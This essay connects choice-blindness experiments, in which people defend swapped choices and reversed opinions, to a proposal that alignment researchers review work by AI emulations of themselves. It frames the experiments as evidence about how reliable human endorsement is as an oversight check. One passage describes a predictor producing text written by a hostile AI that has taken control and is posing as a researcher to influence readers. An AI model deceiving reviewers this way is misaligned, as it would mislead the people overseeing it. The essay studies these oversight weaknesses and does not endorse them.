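# Choice blindness and the endorsement of arguments one never made

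## Emulated researchers, their reviewers and the choice-blindness effect

Choice blindness is a failure to object when you are presented with an option you didn't choose as if you had chosen it. People who show the effect often explain a choice they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues coined the term in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), after an experiment in which people chose the more attractive face from two photographs and were sometimes handed the other one. Psychologists have since used similar swaps with sounds, textures, tastes, smells, and moral and political opinions (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, 2025).

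Choice blindness matters for a proposal in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Under the proposal, an AI system (the emulated researcher, or emulation) reasons and writes as a particular living alignment researcher (the original) would. Developers run many copies of the emulation, or run it for a long time, and the original checks samples of its work. The original endorses a piece of work by saying that it is what they would have concluded or argued. An endorsement is a false acceptance if the work does not match what the original would have concluded independently. The check is useful only if false acceptances are rare, and choice-blindness experiments are the closest thing psychology has to a test of how often they occur.

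### The proposal and its review step

An early version of the idea appears in Michael Cohen's post *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019). Cohen proposed putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them images, videos and audio files, and recording what they typed in response. A learning system would model the group's behaviour, and once the developers were satisfied with the model, they would freeze it and run it. Such imitations could work much faster than people think, and developers could run very many of them. Cohen also thought them fairly safe. People in a house do not try to take over the world, so a learner that weighs hypotheses about them should quickly discard the hypothesis that their behaviour comes from a ruthless planner. One critic replied that a neural network could instead learn to plan in general before it learns the limits that humans put on their own plans.

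John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who posts online as johnswentworth, considered a narrower version in *Human Mimicry Mainly Works When We're Already Close*: simulate a group of alignment researchers and have them solve the problem. Wentworth called this easily the best of the "Dumb Alignment Ideas", and the case for it is short. Simulated researchers should do no worse than the real ones would have done, and they may do better because they can run faster than real time. The training target is also simple. Anyone who tries to write down what an AI system should value can get it wrong, whereas a system that matches a person's output has a target about as good as the person. (Wentworth set aside the separate problem of whether training really produces a system that pursues its target.)

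The post *Project "MIRI as a Service"* (2023) laid out steps for doing this. It argues that, ideally, someone would upload the minds of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long worked on alignment theory, then make thousands of copies and speed them up by orders of magnitude. Since nobody has that technology, the post suggests, as a stopgap, collecting everything a researcher has written, training the best available language model further on those writings, and doing it again whenever a better model comes out.

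A commenter on that post suggested a review step in which the researcher compares the emulation's answers with their own and rates how good a substitute the model is for them on several dimensions. A commenter on Wentworth's post wanted something similar for long runs, with the AI system occasionally querying the real researcher to keep its predictions on track. Comparing answers is a solid check because the researcher has to produce an answer too, but this takes them as much time as doing the work. With thousands of copies to review, there is only time to do this for a few items. For the rest, the original researcher will read what the emulation wrote and say yes or no.

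Automated alignment research in 2026 does not emulate particular researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes language models working on the oversight of stronger models. The agents that Chen, Wen and Kirchner built for *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* run on Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose model, and are not based on any named person. People do use language models to imitate individuals informally. One commenter on the 2025 post *Why there is still one instance of Eliezer Yudkowsky* reports often asking them to comment on drafts as Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI.

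### Predicting a person and simulating one

Wentworth's main objection to the proposal is that he doubts a language model would simulate the researcher at all. An uploaded mind would be the person, running in a stable environment that suits research, whereas a language model predicts text. Wentworth's example is a prompt that asks for a johnswentworth post from the year 2050.

This can go wrong in two ways. The model may stay close to what Wentworth has already published, in which case the post only repeats old ideas. Or the model may extrapolate well, in which case it has to predict what the world will look like in 2050. If it infers that a hostile AI will have taken control by then, the most likely text under Wentworth's name is one that this AI would write while posing as Wentworth to influence the reader. Simulated researchers don't have this problem, since no takeover happens in their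 simulated world. A prompt cannot create that world for the model, because it only selects among the texts that the model expects from the actual one. Getting text from a counterfactual world would require altering the model's internals.

Wentworth measures the limit in bits. If the model assigns probability *p* to humanity surviving advanced AI, then a good outcome needs log₂(1/*p*) bits of optimization, which is 5 bits for a chance of 1 in 32 and about 20 bits for one in a million. The more bits the world needs, the farther the requested text lies from anything the model has seen, and the less useful the prediction is. One commenter objected that an improbable world need not be hard to predict. A long, exact sequence of rainy and sunny days is very improbable, but a model can handle it without difficulty.

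The objection weakens the arithmetic but does not affect the distinction between prediction and simulation. A simulation has to produce only one action, which takes roughly as much computation as the person's own thinking. A predictor has to assign probabilities to everything the person might have done, which can take more. Training for good prediction may therefore yield a system that models the researcher from outside, as a novelist models a character. Such a system could agree with the researcher on every problem in the record and disagree on the next one. The two tasks would converge for a person whose behaviour was nearly deterministic, because predicting an action that is certain is the same task as producing it.

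The commenter who consults an imitation Yudkowsky finds that it lacks the extreme and unusual insight of the real one, and guesses that a thousand pages of unedited thoughts might improve it a good deal. This is one person's impression, but it describes an awkward combination for a reviewer. The imitation has the voice and favourite arguments, which the person imitated recognises fastest, but is weakest where that person would have added something new.

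Wentworth advised asking for work from the near future, such as 2025, because a short extrapolation is safer. No choice of date removes the tension this creates for the review, because work close to the original researcher's record is easy to check but adds little, while the more distant work that is the reason for building an emulation leaves the original with the least to check it against.

### Authorship, endorsement and correctness

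A reviewer can be asked whether they wrote a memo, whether they would have reached its conclusion, and whether it is correct. It is easy to answer one of these questions in place of another, even though the answers can differ.

Ana, an invented researcher, has published for ten years on how to train language models to be honest. Her emulation writes a memo on a question she has never worked on, whether a lab should let its models keep private notes that no human reads. The memo concludes that it should not, since hidden notes would teach a model to hide things. Ana reads it, finds premises she has defended in print, and says she would have concluded the same. The conclusion may still be wrong, for example because models whose notes people read learn to leave out the revealing parts. If the memo had used that point to argue for private notes, it might have been right, even though Ana might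 never have reached that conclusion on her own. And if the emulation copies out a page that Ana wrote in 2019, she is its author but may no longer hold the view it expresses.

Ana's files settle the question of authorship, and at least part of the field has separate tests for correctness. Chen and colleagues chose alignment failures that public benchmarks already measure, so they can judge a fix by its score without relying on fallible human judgment. They contrast this with tasks that are hard to supervise, where human mistakes can let an automated researcher's errors pass. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. Carlsmith thinks much alignment research resembles normal science, which humanity has a good record of evaluating. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate because the method is mostly that "humans think about it",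 which Carlsmith considers comparatively weak.

A reviewer can test the original's endorsement of an emulation's answer only if the original has already worked on the problem. The reviewer can then check an old notebook to see whether the emulation reached the same conclusion. On a new problem, no such record exists. The reviewer has to ask what the original would have concluded, and the only person to ask is the original, who by then has read the emulation's answer.

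The question is also vague about whether Ana would have concluded this in an afternoon or after the months of reading that her emulation has done. Even a perfect copy would drift away from her as it worked, since it would have read and thought things that she has not. When she says yes, she may mean that she would have reached the conclusion alone or that the memo has just persuaded her, and it can be hard for her to tell which. Her being persuaded is poor evidence that the emulation thinks as she does, because a skilful writer with quite different views could have persuaded her too.

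Many of the problems that people would hand to an emulation have no test other than endorsement, so we can't always drop endorsement and ask only about correctness. For some of these problems, matching human thinking may be part of what makes an answer good. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, argues that AI systems will have to extend human concepts to new situations, and that they should do so in ways that humans would endorse on reflection. We may care about a particular method of extending our concepts because it is ours, whether or not it is objectively correct. Carlsmith also grants that we might have no clear sense of what our method is. In that case, the original can't check the emulation's reasoning against a rule and has to rely on a feeling of recognition when reading the result, which is the feeling that choice-blindness experiments test.

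### How a swap trial works

In a swap trial, a participant chooses between two options, such as two photographs. The experimenter secretly replaces the chosen option with the other one, by sleight of hand in some studies and on a computer screen in others, then presents the replacement as the participant's own choice and asks for the reasons behind it. Most trials in a session involve no swap, which keeps suspicion low and lets the experimenter compare ordinary explanations with those from swap trials.

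Choice-blindness experiments have an advantage over any review of an emulation because the experimenter knows what the participant chose, whereas Ana has no such record to check against when she reads a memo on a new subject. Participants can also consult their memory of a real choice made moments earlier. Ana has no such memory, which should make her worse at catching a mismatch. But she knows that a machine wrote the memo, and her job is to find fault with it. Participants have no reason to expect a trick, and experimenters do not encourage them to report one, as Grassi and colleagues point out, so Ana should do better in this respect. We cannot tell by reasoning alone which difference matters more.

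Researchers classify detection by whether and when the participant speaks up. Concurrent detection is an objection at the moment of the swap. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014), a study with participants in Singapore, counted typed explanations that contained a remark such as "I didn't choose this face". Grassi and colleagues, who had two raters judge spoken explanations, also counted those that clearly referred to the picture the participant had really chosen, even if the participant didn't complain.

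Retrospective detection is a report that comes only when the experimenter asks afterwards, so its meaning depends heavily on how the experimenter asks. In the Singapore study, experimenters asked a general question about problems with the task, which participants could answer without learning that there was a trick. Grassi and colleagues also explained the trick and then had participants pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet that showed every pair. People who have just heard about a manipulation may like to think that they had noticed it, so simply saying they did is weak evidence. It is much harder to pick out the right pairs through wishful thinking.

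In covert detection, a participant notices the swap but does not say so, and may even give reasons for the wrong picture while knowing it is wrong. A correct retrospective report suggests covert detection but does not prove it, because a participant who remembers the original choice could work out only at the end that something had changed. Grassi and colleagues therefore also measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, while the picture was on the screen.

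What the participant says in the third step may be confabulation, which means sincerely giving reasons for a choice or opinion that one did not have. Philosophers use the word more broadly. For Jefferson (2018), in *Confabulation, Rationalisation and Morality*, everyday confabulation covers sincerely believed explanations of behaviour that are ill-grounded and normally inaccurate. According to Lisa Bortolotti's *Stranger than Fiction*, people confabulate only if they are ignorant of some key causes of their attitude or choice and make an ill-grounded claim about those causes. They need not have a memory disorder or any wish to deceive, and they can confabulate about a choice they really made. Confabulation is easier to diagnose in a swap trial, because the participant never made the choice they are explaining. It is clearest when the stated reason mentions something that only the replacement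 has, which cannot have played any part in the original decision. In a review of written work, the counterpart would be an original who explains their agreement by citing a step that appears only in the emulation's argument.

Bortolotti adds that people who confabulate may, but need not, commit themselves to further beliefs that fit the invented explanation. An original who defends a memo in front of colleagues could acquire opinions this way, and the next memo would then look even more like their own.

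A participant who praises the wrong face may be confabulating and believe every word, or may have covertly detected the switch and be humouring the experimenter. A transcript does not always show which. Ana's signature on the memo is ambiguous in the same way. If she notices that the memo departs from her views and signs it anyway, because it seems close enough or because everyone expects a signature, the remedy is to make refusal easy and ordinary. If she does not notice, telling her she may object will not help. She needs something to compare the memo with, and on a new problem that means writing down her own view before she reads the emulation's.

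## Swapped choices: faces, food and money

Most participants in swap trials miss the swap, even though they made the real choice only seconds earlier.

### The card trick

In the 2005 experiment, Johansson and colleagues showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then laid both cards face down and slid the chosen one across the table. For three of the pairs, the experimenter instead slid across a hidden card showing the other face and covered the chosen card with a sleeve. The participant picked up the new card and explained the choice. The researchers excluded two people who noticed the trick because it was done clumsily, which left 118 people and 354 swap trials.

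Participants gave some sign of noticing at the moment of the swap on 46 trials, or 13%. Afterwards an interviewer asked increasingly pointed questions, explained the trick, and let anyone who now thought they had noticed it look through their pictures for the swapped ones. The researchers counted correct picks even from people who also made wrong ones. On this generous count, detection reached 26%. If the interviewer had stopped after asking whether anything seemed odd, the researchers would have counted only one detection after the fact.

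A participant who catches one swap starts watching for others, so the researchers also calculated detection rates that leave out every trial after a person's first detection. These rates were lower. When the original reviews an emulation's work, the rates that include all trials are the fairer comparison, because the original starts with some suspicion.

Some participants saw each pair for two seconds, some for five, and some for as long as they liked. Those with unlimited time caught more swaps, but two seconds and five seconds gave about the same result. Even with unlimited time and the less similar pairs, people objected on the spot in no more than 27% of trials. Similarity made no difference to how often they caught swaps, although independent judges had scored one set of pairs 5.7 out of 10 for similarity and the other 3.4. If people compared the face in their hand with a memory of the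 one they chose, a bigger difference should be easier to spot, so perhaps many of them make no comparison. Eye-tracking in an earlier computer version with 18 people did show them attending to the faces both while choosing and while explaining, and they caught 37% of the swaps.

Raters who did not know which trials were swapped found no difference between explanations from swapped and ordinary trials in length, certainty, emotion or detail, or in how often people laughed or had nothing to say. Participants questioned their motives slightly more often after a swap, though they did so in only 5% of reports. Some reasons fitted only the replacement, as when someone who chose a blonde woman cites dark hair. Others fitted only the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the face in the replacement photo was solemn.

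Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people may also be confabulating when they explain choices they really made. The evidence for this is thin, because the explanations were too short for true and invented reasons to differ much. They averaged 33 characters on ordinary trials and 38 on swap trials, or six to seven words, and a reason like "she has a nice face" could apply to any face.

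The interviewer also described the experiment as hypothetical to people who had shown no suspicion, and asked whether they would notice such a swap. 84% of those who had missed every swap said they would. Someone who is sure they could tell that a memo wasn't theirs may be just as wrong, so their confidence shouldn't count for much. However, the researchers had no doubt that most participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if the task had been to look for them.

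### Jam, tea and pensions

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, took the method to a supermarket in Lund, Sweden, where they posed as consultants checking the quality of the stock. They asked 180 shoppers to compare two jams by taste and two teas by smell, then to sample the preferred one again and explain their choice. One of the two comparisons was a swap trial. Each jar was two containers glued bottom to bottom, with a lid at each end, and an experimenter turned it over while putting the lid back on.

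Shoppers objected straight away in 14.4% of jam swaps and 13.8% of tea swaps. The totals rose to 33.3% for jam and 32.2% for tea when the researchers also counted people who said afterwards that they had noticed, and people who remarked that the second sample was somehow stronger or sweeter without realising it was a different product. Shoppers caught fewer than half the swaps even between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, or between teas smelling of mango and of aniseed. Unlike with faces, they caught swaps more often between the least similar pairs than between the most similar ones.

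The shoppers rated the products easy to tell apart, at 7.3 out of 10 for jam and 8.0 for tea, and those who missed a swap gave much the same ratings as those whose choice wasn't swapped. So weak senses don't explain the missed swaps. Shoppers who missed a swap also felt no less confident in their choice.

Half the shoppers knew they would receive the product they chose as a gift, which the researchers expected to sharpen their attention. The gift made no difference to detection for jam, but for tea, detection was 19.6% with the gift and 46.3% without it. Hall and colleagues suspect that some shoppers without a gift claimed to have noticed the swap when they had not, and that having something at stake made people more truthful. They also mention that a gift might make people less willing to complain. Under either explanation, expecting to keep the product did not help shoppers catch the swap.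 The researchers accept that this must have limits, since nobody would fail to notice going home from their wedding with a stranger.

McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, tested a more complex decision. They recruited 100 people in Ireland and analysed data from 98. Participants read the brochure of a fictional pension company, chose three to six funds from a list of ten to twelve, and divided an imaginary contribution among them, spending 4.7 minutes on average. An experimenter typed in the portfolio, which appeared on a screen about five seconds later for the participant to explain. In the second of five rounds, the experimenter swapped one fund for a similar one, and in the fourth, for one with a very different level of risk.

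Participants caught 24.5% of the subtle swaps and 33.8% of the gross ones. A session ended as soon as someone caught a swap, so the people who caught the subtle one never faced the gross one. The overall detection rate was 28.5% as measured, and would be 37.2% if all those people would have caught the gross swap too.

Raters then sorted the 115 explanations that participants gave for funds they had not chosen. In 20%, the reasons contradicted the original choice. One participant had picked a low-risk fund of American and European bonds and then praised the boom in Asia. Another 18% were vague, irrelevant or missing. The remaining 62% described the fund the participant had chosen, although the screen showed a different one. The raters agreed only moderately, but they had instructions not to count doubtful cases as changes of preference, so 20% is a cautious figure.

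The 62% still had their own reasons but did not check them against the screen, which is a different mistake from confabulation. An original could make the same mistake with a memo by recognising the topic and reciting an argument they have made before, without noticing that the memo argues something else. Their reasons would be genuine and would sound right to listeners, so the mistake would show only if somebody compared those reasons with the memo.

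### Stakes and familiarity

One objection to the face experiments is that people may care little which of two strangers is prettier. Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, with 87 German pupils aged 11 to 16. The pupils chose between pictures of things such as wall colours and vending machines. Some heard that their headmaster would use the answers to decide on changes to their school, while the others chose with no mention of their school. The researchers swapped only the choice of classroom chairs, which other pupils had rated the most important item. Of the pupils who thought their answers counted, 11.1% objected on the spot, compared with 9.5% of the others.

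The researchers then tested 117 children aged 7 to 10, using a box that let the experimenter swap toys out of sight. The children either said which toy they liked better or answered a factual question, such as which animal was faster. The children caught more than half the swaps. They objected slightly more often at the time when the question was about their own preference (57.3% against 51.3%), but that gap could easily be chance. They also identified more of the preference swaps afterwards (65.0% against 54.7%), though this difference was significant in only one of two analyses. The comparison is also imperfect because the two tasks could differ in difficulty as well as in personal relevance.

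In Somerville and McGowan (2016), *Can chocolate cure blindness?*, a large sample of children aged 8 to 12 showed the usual choice blindness for faces, but only 10–20% of participants missed a swap between chocolates. Children who liked chocolate more caught more swaps, but detection did not depend on how strongly they preferred one chocolate to another or on whether they actually received the one they chose.

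These results fit together if knowing the options matters more for catching a swap than caring about the outcome. The gift of jam and the headmaster's plans did little to help people notice swaps, while children who knew chocolate well were very good at it. The pension data also support this, since each additional correct answer on a short test of financial knowledge went with an 8-point higher chance of catching a swap. However, people who already had a pension were 25 points less likely to catch one, and McLaughlin and Somerville speculate that they were less interested in the task. Names may also help, since a child who picked the lion over the tiger needs to remember only one word, while unfamiliar faces have no names to remember.

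In the pension study, each fund added to a portfolio also lowered the chance of detecting a swap by about 6 points. Even a short memo has more parts than a portfolio of six funds, so changes to it may be harder to notice. Half the participants had read a warning that employers might change people's pension preferences without their consent, but it did not help them catch the swaps. A general reminder to be careful may do equally little for an original reading an emulation's memo. Expertise should help more, at least on familiar problems.

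### What people prefer afterwards

Accepting a replacement can change what people choose next. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) repeated the card trick with 40 people and 120 swap trials, then had everyone choose again from the same pairs without swaps. Participants picked the same face both times in 93.3% of ordinary pairs, but in only 56.6% of swapped pairs. When they had missed the swap, the figure was 43.8%, so they more often picked the face they had originally rejected.

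The last figure probably exaggerates the effect, because people with weak preferences may be more likely both to miss a swap and to change their minds. The 56.6% figure avoids this problem by including the swaps that people caught. Participants may also have come to like the replacement because they had looked at it for longer. To test this, the researchers recruited 40 more people and openly gave half of them a rejected face to look at for ten seconds. These people repeated their first choice in 78.3% of such pairs, compared with about 62% for participants who went through real swap trials. Believing that you chose something therefore seems to make it more appealing, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the belief from the effect of explaining the choice.

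*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, the study from Singapore, raises a further objection. In the experiment with 40 people, participants rated both faces immediately after explaining their choice, always starting with the one they had supposedly chosen. They could save effort by giving the first face the higher score, and that score might influence later ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because the follow-up with swaps but no ratings also changed people's choices. It is still a good reason to separate choosing from rating, and the Singapore researchers collected their ratings about six minutes after the choices.

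They still found a shift, though a smaller one. They measured how much higher people rated the face they had originally chosen than the one they had rejected, in standard deviations of each person's ratings. The gap was 0.68 when people had only chosen, 0.91 when they had also explained a real choice, and 0.38 after a swap. On average, people still preferred their original choice after a swap, but by less. Explaining a real choice had strengthened the preference.

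The shift had faded by about two weeks. Twenty-five of the 32 participants rated the faces again 9 to 29 days later (16 on average), and the gap was then between 0.54 and 0.58 for all three kinds of trial. The researchers took no measurements between six minutes and nine days, so it is unclear whether the effect lasted a week. The participants had explained each choice once and had no reason to think about it again. The effect might last longer in a researcher who went on to defend an endorsed memo to colleagues.

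People can also make the opposite mistake. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people confidently rejected faces they had wanted after reaching them through an incorrect action, and that this too changed their later preferences. Someone might likewise disown work that matches their views because something unrelated to its content feels wrong.

### From quick choices to considered work

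The number of people who seem to notice a swap depends a good deal on how the experimenter asks. The table shows the share of swap trials in which people objected on the spot, and the highest detection rate the researchers found with later questions.

| Experiment | People | Swap trials | Objected at once | Highest rate after later questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, Johansson and colleagues, 2005 | 118 | 354 | 13% | 26% |
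| Jam and tea, Hall and colleagues | 177 | 177 | 14% | 33% |
| Pension funds, McLaughlin and Somerville | 98 | 174 | 25% | 37%, partly assumed |
| Faces, Johansson and colleagues, 2013 | 40 | 120 | 11% | 33% |
| Faces, the Singapore study | 32 | 160 | 17% | 81% of people |
| School items, Sauerland and colleagues | 87 | 87 | 10% | 56% |

The last two rows differ from the others because the experimenters told participants there had been two groups, one with swaps and one without, and asked which they had been in. Everyone had seen swaps, so a guess would have been right about half the time. The 56% is stronger evidence than the 81%, because the pupils also had to identify the swapped pair. Some of them may have noticed at the time and kept quiet.

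Noticing one swap did not guarantee noticing another. Of the 12 people in Singapore who objected at least once, seven missed a later swap, and only one caught all five. Scores on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers did not predict who would catch swaps. Among people who had already caught one swap, the best predictor of catching another was how certain they had felt about the choice itself.

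These experiments show that people will give reasons for a choice they did not make, sometimes reasons that apply only to the option swapped in. The effect appeared with photographs, jam and pension funds, so it is not limited to one kind of material. The experiments can't show that a researcher would do the same with a conclusion reached over months, because even the pension choices took under five minutes and had no consequences.

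McLaughlin and Somerville found that each extra minute spent on a portfolio was associated with a 4-point higher chance of detection. This trend can't simply be extended to work that takes weeks, since 25 extra minutes would already add 100 points. The people who took longer may also have been more careful to begin with. Johansson and colleagues avoided this second problem in 2005 by assigning viewing times. Unlimited time improved detection, but they tested only a task that most people felt they could do in two seconds.

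Reviewing an emulation is in one respect harder than the task in any of these experiments. Developers build an emulation to sound like the original, so its mistakes will tend to resemble the original's real views, whereas the rejected jam was simply another jam. But a researcher's conclusion also rests on reasons worked out beforehand, and a swapped conclusion would clash with them. Participants choosing between two faces have few such reasons, so experiments of this kind can't test how well those reasons protect against accepting a swap.

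## Swapped opinions: moral, political and religious surveys

James Moore and Patrick Haggard suggested in 2006 that moral decisions would be a harder test of choice blindness than faces. A group at Lund University set out to run such a test, and tried tiny magnets and vanishing ink before settling on a slip of paper and some glue (Strandberg, 2020, *The malleability of political attitudes*).

### Reversing an answer on paper

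In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate twelve statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Of these people, 81 rated general principles, such as whether an action can be permissible if it might harm the innocent. The other 79 rated issues from the Swedish news, such as whether the state should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

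The survey covered two pages on a clipboard. On the first page, a lightly glued slip carried some of the statements and hid their opposites underneath. When participants folded this page behind the clipboard to reach the next one, the slip stuck to stronger glue on the back. When they turned back, their ratings were the same, but the statements on the slip had been replaced by their opposites. Someone who had strongly agreed that the state ought to be forbidden from monitoring email now seemed to strongly agree that the state ought to be permitted to do so.

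The experimenter asked participants to read out three of their answers, two of which were now reversed, and to explain them. After each statement the experimenter repeated the position ("so you do agree that...") to prevent misunderstandings. To make objecting easy, the researchers set no time limit and promised not to judge anyone's opinions. Participants could also explain a reversed answer as the familiar mistake of ticking the wrong box.

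Participants objected on the spot to 33.8% of the swapped principles and 48.6% of the swapped issues. After explaining the trick, the researchers also counted people who said they had felt something was wrong and could point to the altered statements, which raised detection to 44.4% for principles and 50.0% for issues. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of their two swaps. Politically active people caught more of the swapped issues on the spot, and after controlling for this, the researchers found no difference between principles and issues. Almost nobody suspected a trick, and people who objected thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

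People caught the swap more often when their rating was closer to either end of the scale. But they still missed 31.4% of the swaps when they had chosen the most extreme rating, accepting a move from 1 to 9 or from 9 to 1. People who described their moral opinions in general as strong were no more likely to catch a swap than anyone else.

The researchers then asked three raters, who did not know the speakers' original answers, to read transcripts of the explanations and guess where on the scale each speaker stood. For ordinary answers, the guesses had a correlation of 0.59 with the speaker's rating. For missed swaps, they had a correlation of 0.71 with the reversed rating. The arguments for false answers therefore fitted those answers at least as well as the arguments for real answers fitted theirs. For 53% of participants, all three raters agreed that the person had argued for the opposite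 of their original view in at least one swap trial.

Strandberg gives an example from a later study in which a man marked 85% agreement with legalising downloads of copyrighted material for personal use, then saw his mark at 10%. He said it might seem strange for him to be against it, since he downloads things all the time, but it felt wrong when he thought of the people in the entertainment industry who lose income.

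In the pension study, by contrast, most explanations still described the fund that the person had really chosen. This may be because the pension participants looked at a whole portfolio on a screen, whereas the survey participants read a single statement aloud and heard the experimenter repeat what their answer meant. Attending to the exact claim stops people from reciting old reasons for something else, but it does not make them notice that the claim isn't theirs. Someone who read aloud each conclusion of a memo drafted for them before signing it would avoid giving reasons for a different conclusion, but could still endorse one they had never reached.

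*I once was blind* (McKay, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with questions about religion, such as whether there is life after death and whether religion is a force for good in the world. A substantial portion of participants endorsed and justified reversed versions of their own answers. The swaps had an effect of more than one standard deviation on religious attitudes measured afterwards. Religious participants were no less likely than atheists to notice a swap.

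### From single answers to a vote

An opinion survey has no consequences, so participants may not care what it records. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) tested a weightier decision, how to vote, in the final stretch of the 2010 Swedish election campaign. Participants marked their voting intention on a 100 mm line between the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, then rated twelve issues on which the coalitions disagreed, such as petrol taxes and nuclear power. As they did so, the experimenter secretly filled in a matching strip with answers that favoured the other side, then stuck it over the originals.

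The researchers altered the survey answers of 113 people and left those of another 47 alone. On average they altered 6.8 of the twelve answers, by 36 mm each. Participants explained about four of their altered answers and corrected only 22% of the altered answers. The experimenter then laid a coloured template over the sheet and counted with the participant how many answers favoured each coalition. For 92% of participants the total favoured the side they had originally opposed, and all of these participants accepted it as their own.

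The researchers call this acceptance both obvious and remarkable. It is obvious because anyone who has accepted the answers has no grounds for rejecting the total. A person who approves their emulation's reasoning one step at a time could reach an unwelcome conclusion in the same way, because each approval makes the next one harder to refuse.

Participants then marked their voting intention again. On average it had moved 15.9 mm towards the altered total, compared with 1.7 mm in the group with unaltered answers. Of the participants, 10% switched from one coalition to the other, 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided, and 6% went from undecided to supporting one. The researchers report that 48% were willing to consider a shift, but this includes 12% who were undecided both before and after, so only about 35% changed category. These figures measure intentions stated minutes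 after the swap, before the researchers revealed it, not actual votes. About half of those whom the swap did not influence said their ideological identity or voting history mattered more to them than the total.

Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment before Argentina's 2015 presidential election, in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*. Magicians acting as researchers surveyed 56 people in the street in Buenos Aires. Participants detected 40% of the 131 altered answers they had to explain, so they missed swaps about as often as people in other surveys. But none of those who had named a candidate changed their voting intention. Some of them said they felt strongly against the other party, and others said the questions had not touched on their real political beliefs.

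Part of the difference comes from the measurements. The Swedes could move a few millimetres along a line, whereas the Argentines said which candidate they would vote for, so a small shift would not have shown up in their answers. The only comparable Swedish figure is the 10% who switched sides completely. If Argentines had switched at the same rate, the chance of seeing no switches among about 50 people would be only around 0.5%, so measurement probably isn't the whole explanation. Argentine politics was deeply divided for and against the sitting government, and a vote cast out of loyalty to a side may not depend much on opinions about particular policies.

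The researchers also put the survey online, and 3,106 people finished it. The website showed each person four of their answers again, and in the swap group it had altered two of them. It then told everyone, whatever their answers, that a complex algorithm had placed them closer to the candidate they did not intend to vote for. Only 5% of the swap group changed their voting intention, against 3.9% of the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. This was a weaker test than the Swedish one, because participants had to trust the algorithm's result, while the Swedish participants had counted up the answers themselves.

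In *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), Strandberg, Olson and colleagues asked participants to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on twelve leadership traits during the 2016 US presidential campaign. The researchers then moved most of the extreme ratings towards the middle, into a zone they labelled open-minded. Participants corrected 12% of the altered ratings on paper and 41% online. Most participants then explained why they were so open-minded, 94% on paper and 72% online. The swaps did not change how competent participants thought the candidates were overall, or how much they favoured them.

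Of the three election studies, only the Swedish one changed the broader judgement that the answers were supposed to support. A person can accept several false answers and still hold the same general view. So when someone checks an emulation's work, an original whose overall outlook hasn't changed may still have accepted many specific claims that don't fit it.

The surveys in the table have detection rates from 12% to 58%. The following sections describe two of them, studies of policy opinions by Strandberg's group from 2018 and 2019.

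| Survey | People, including controls | What the researchers did to the answer | Swaps noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral principles, Hall and colleagues, 2012 | 81 | Reversed the statement | 44% |
| Moral issues, Hall and colleagues, 2012 | 79 | Reversed the statement | 50% |
| Swedish election, Hall and colleagues, 2013 | 160 | Moved the mark by 36 mm on average | 22% |
| Argentine election, street, Rieznik and colleagues | 56 | Moved the mark to the other side | 40% |
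| Argentine election, online, Rieznik and colleagues | 3,106 | Moved the mark just past the middle | 45% |
| Clinton and Trump, paper, Strandberg and colleagues, 2020 | 136 | Moved extreme marks to the middle | 12% |
| Clinton and Trump, online, Strandberg and colleagues, 2020 | 498 | Moved extreme marks to the middle | 41% |
| Policy opinions, Strandberg and colleagues, 2018 | 140 and 232 | Moved the mark well past the middle | 48% and 50% |
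| Policy opinions, Strandberg and colleagues, 2019 | 118 | Moved the mark anywhere on the other side | 58% |

The American study suggests that whether a survey is on paper or online affects how many swaps people notice. Strandberg points out that people expect ink on paper not to change, whereas they have seen websites malfunction. But the online participants also typed their explanations instead of speaking to an experimenter, and had more detailed instructions to look over their ratings. The moral survey was on paper too, and people noticed almost half of its swaps, so the medium can't explain all the variation in detection rates between studies.

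Some of the swaps counted as noticed may not have been detected. On the Argentine website, people asked to change about 7% of the answers that nobody had altered, because they had changed their minds or had been careless the first time. The same reasons probably explain a few of the 45% counted as noticed. Likewise, a reviewer who rejects an emulation's memo may be rejecting something they would have written last month.

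### Opinions a week later

The researchers revealed the trick at the end of the moral and election surveys, so those surveys could not show whether a swap has lasting effects. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) waited a week before revealing it. They analysed data from 140 people recruited on a university campus in Lund. On a tablet, participants marked a 100 mm line to rate each of twelve policy statements about health care, education and the environment, and marked how confident they were in each answer. The tablet then showed them four of their answers again, two of which it had moved to the opposite side of the line.

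Half of the participants had to read out each statement and say what their mark meant, and the other half also had to explain their reasons. Everyone could press a button to change an answer, and the experimenter pointed this out to anyone who hesitated. A few minutes later, participants filled in a paper survey that included the four statements again, with blank scales, and about six days later they filled in another.

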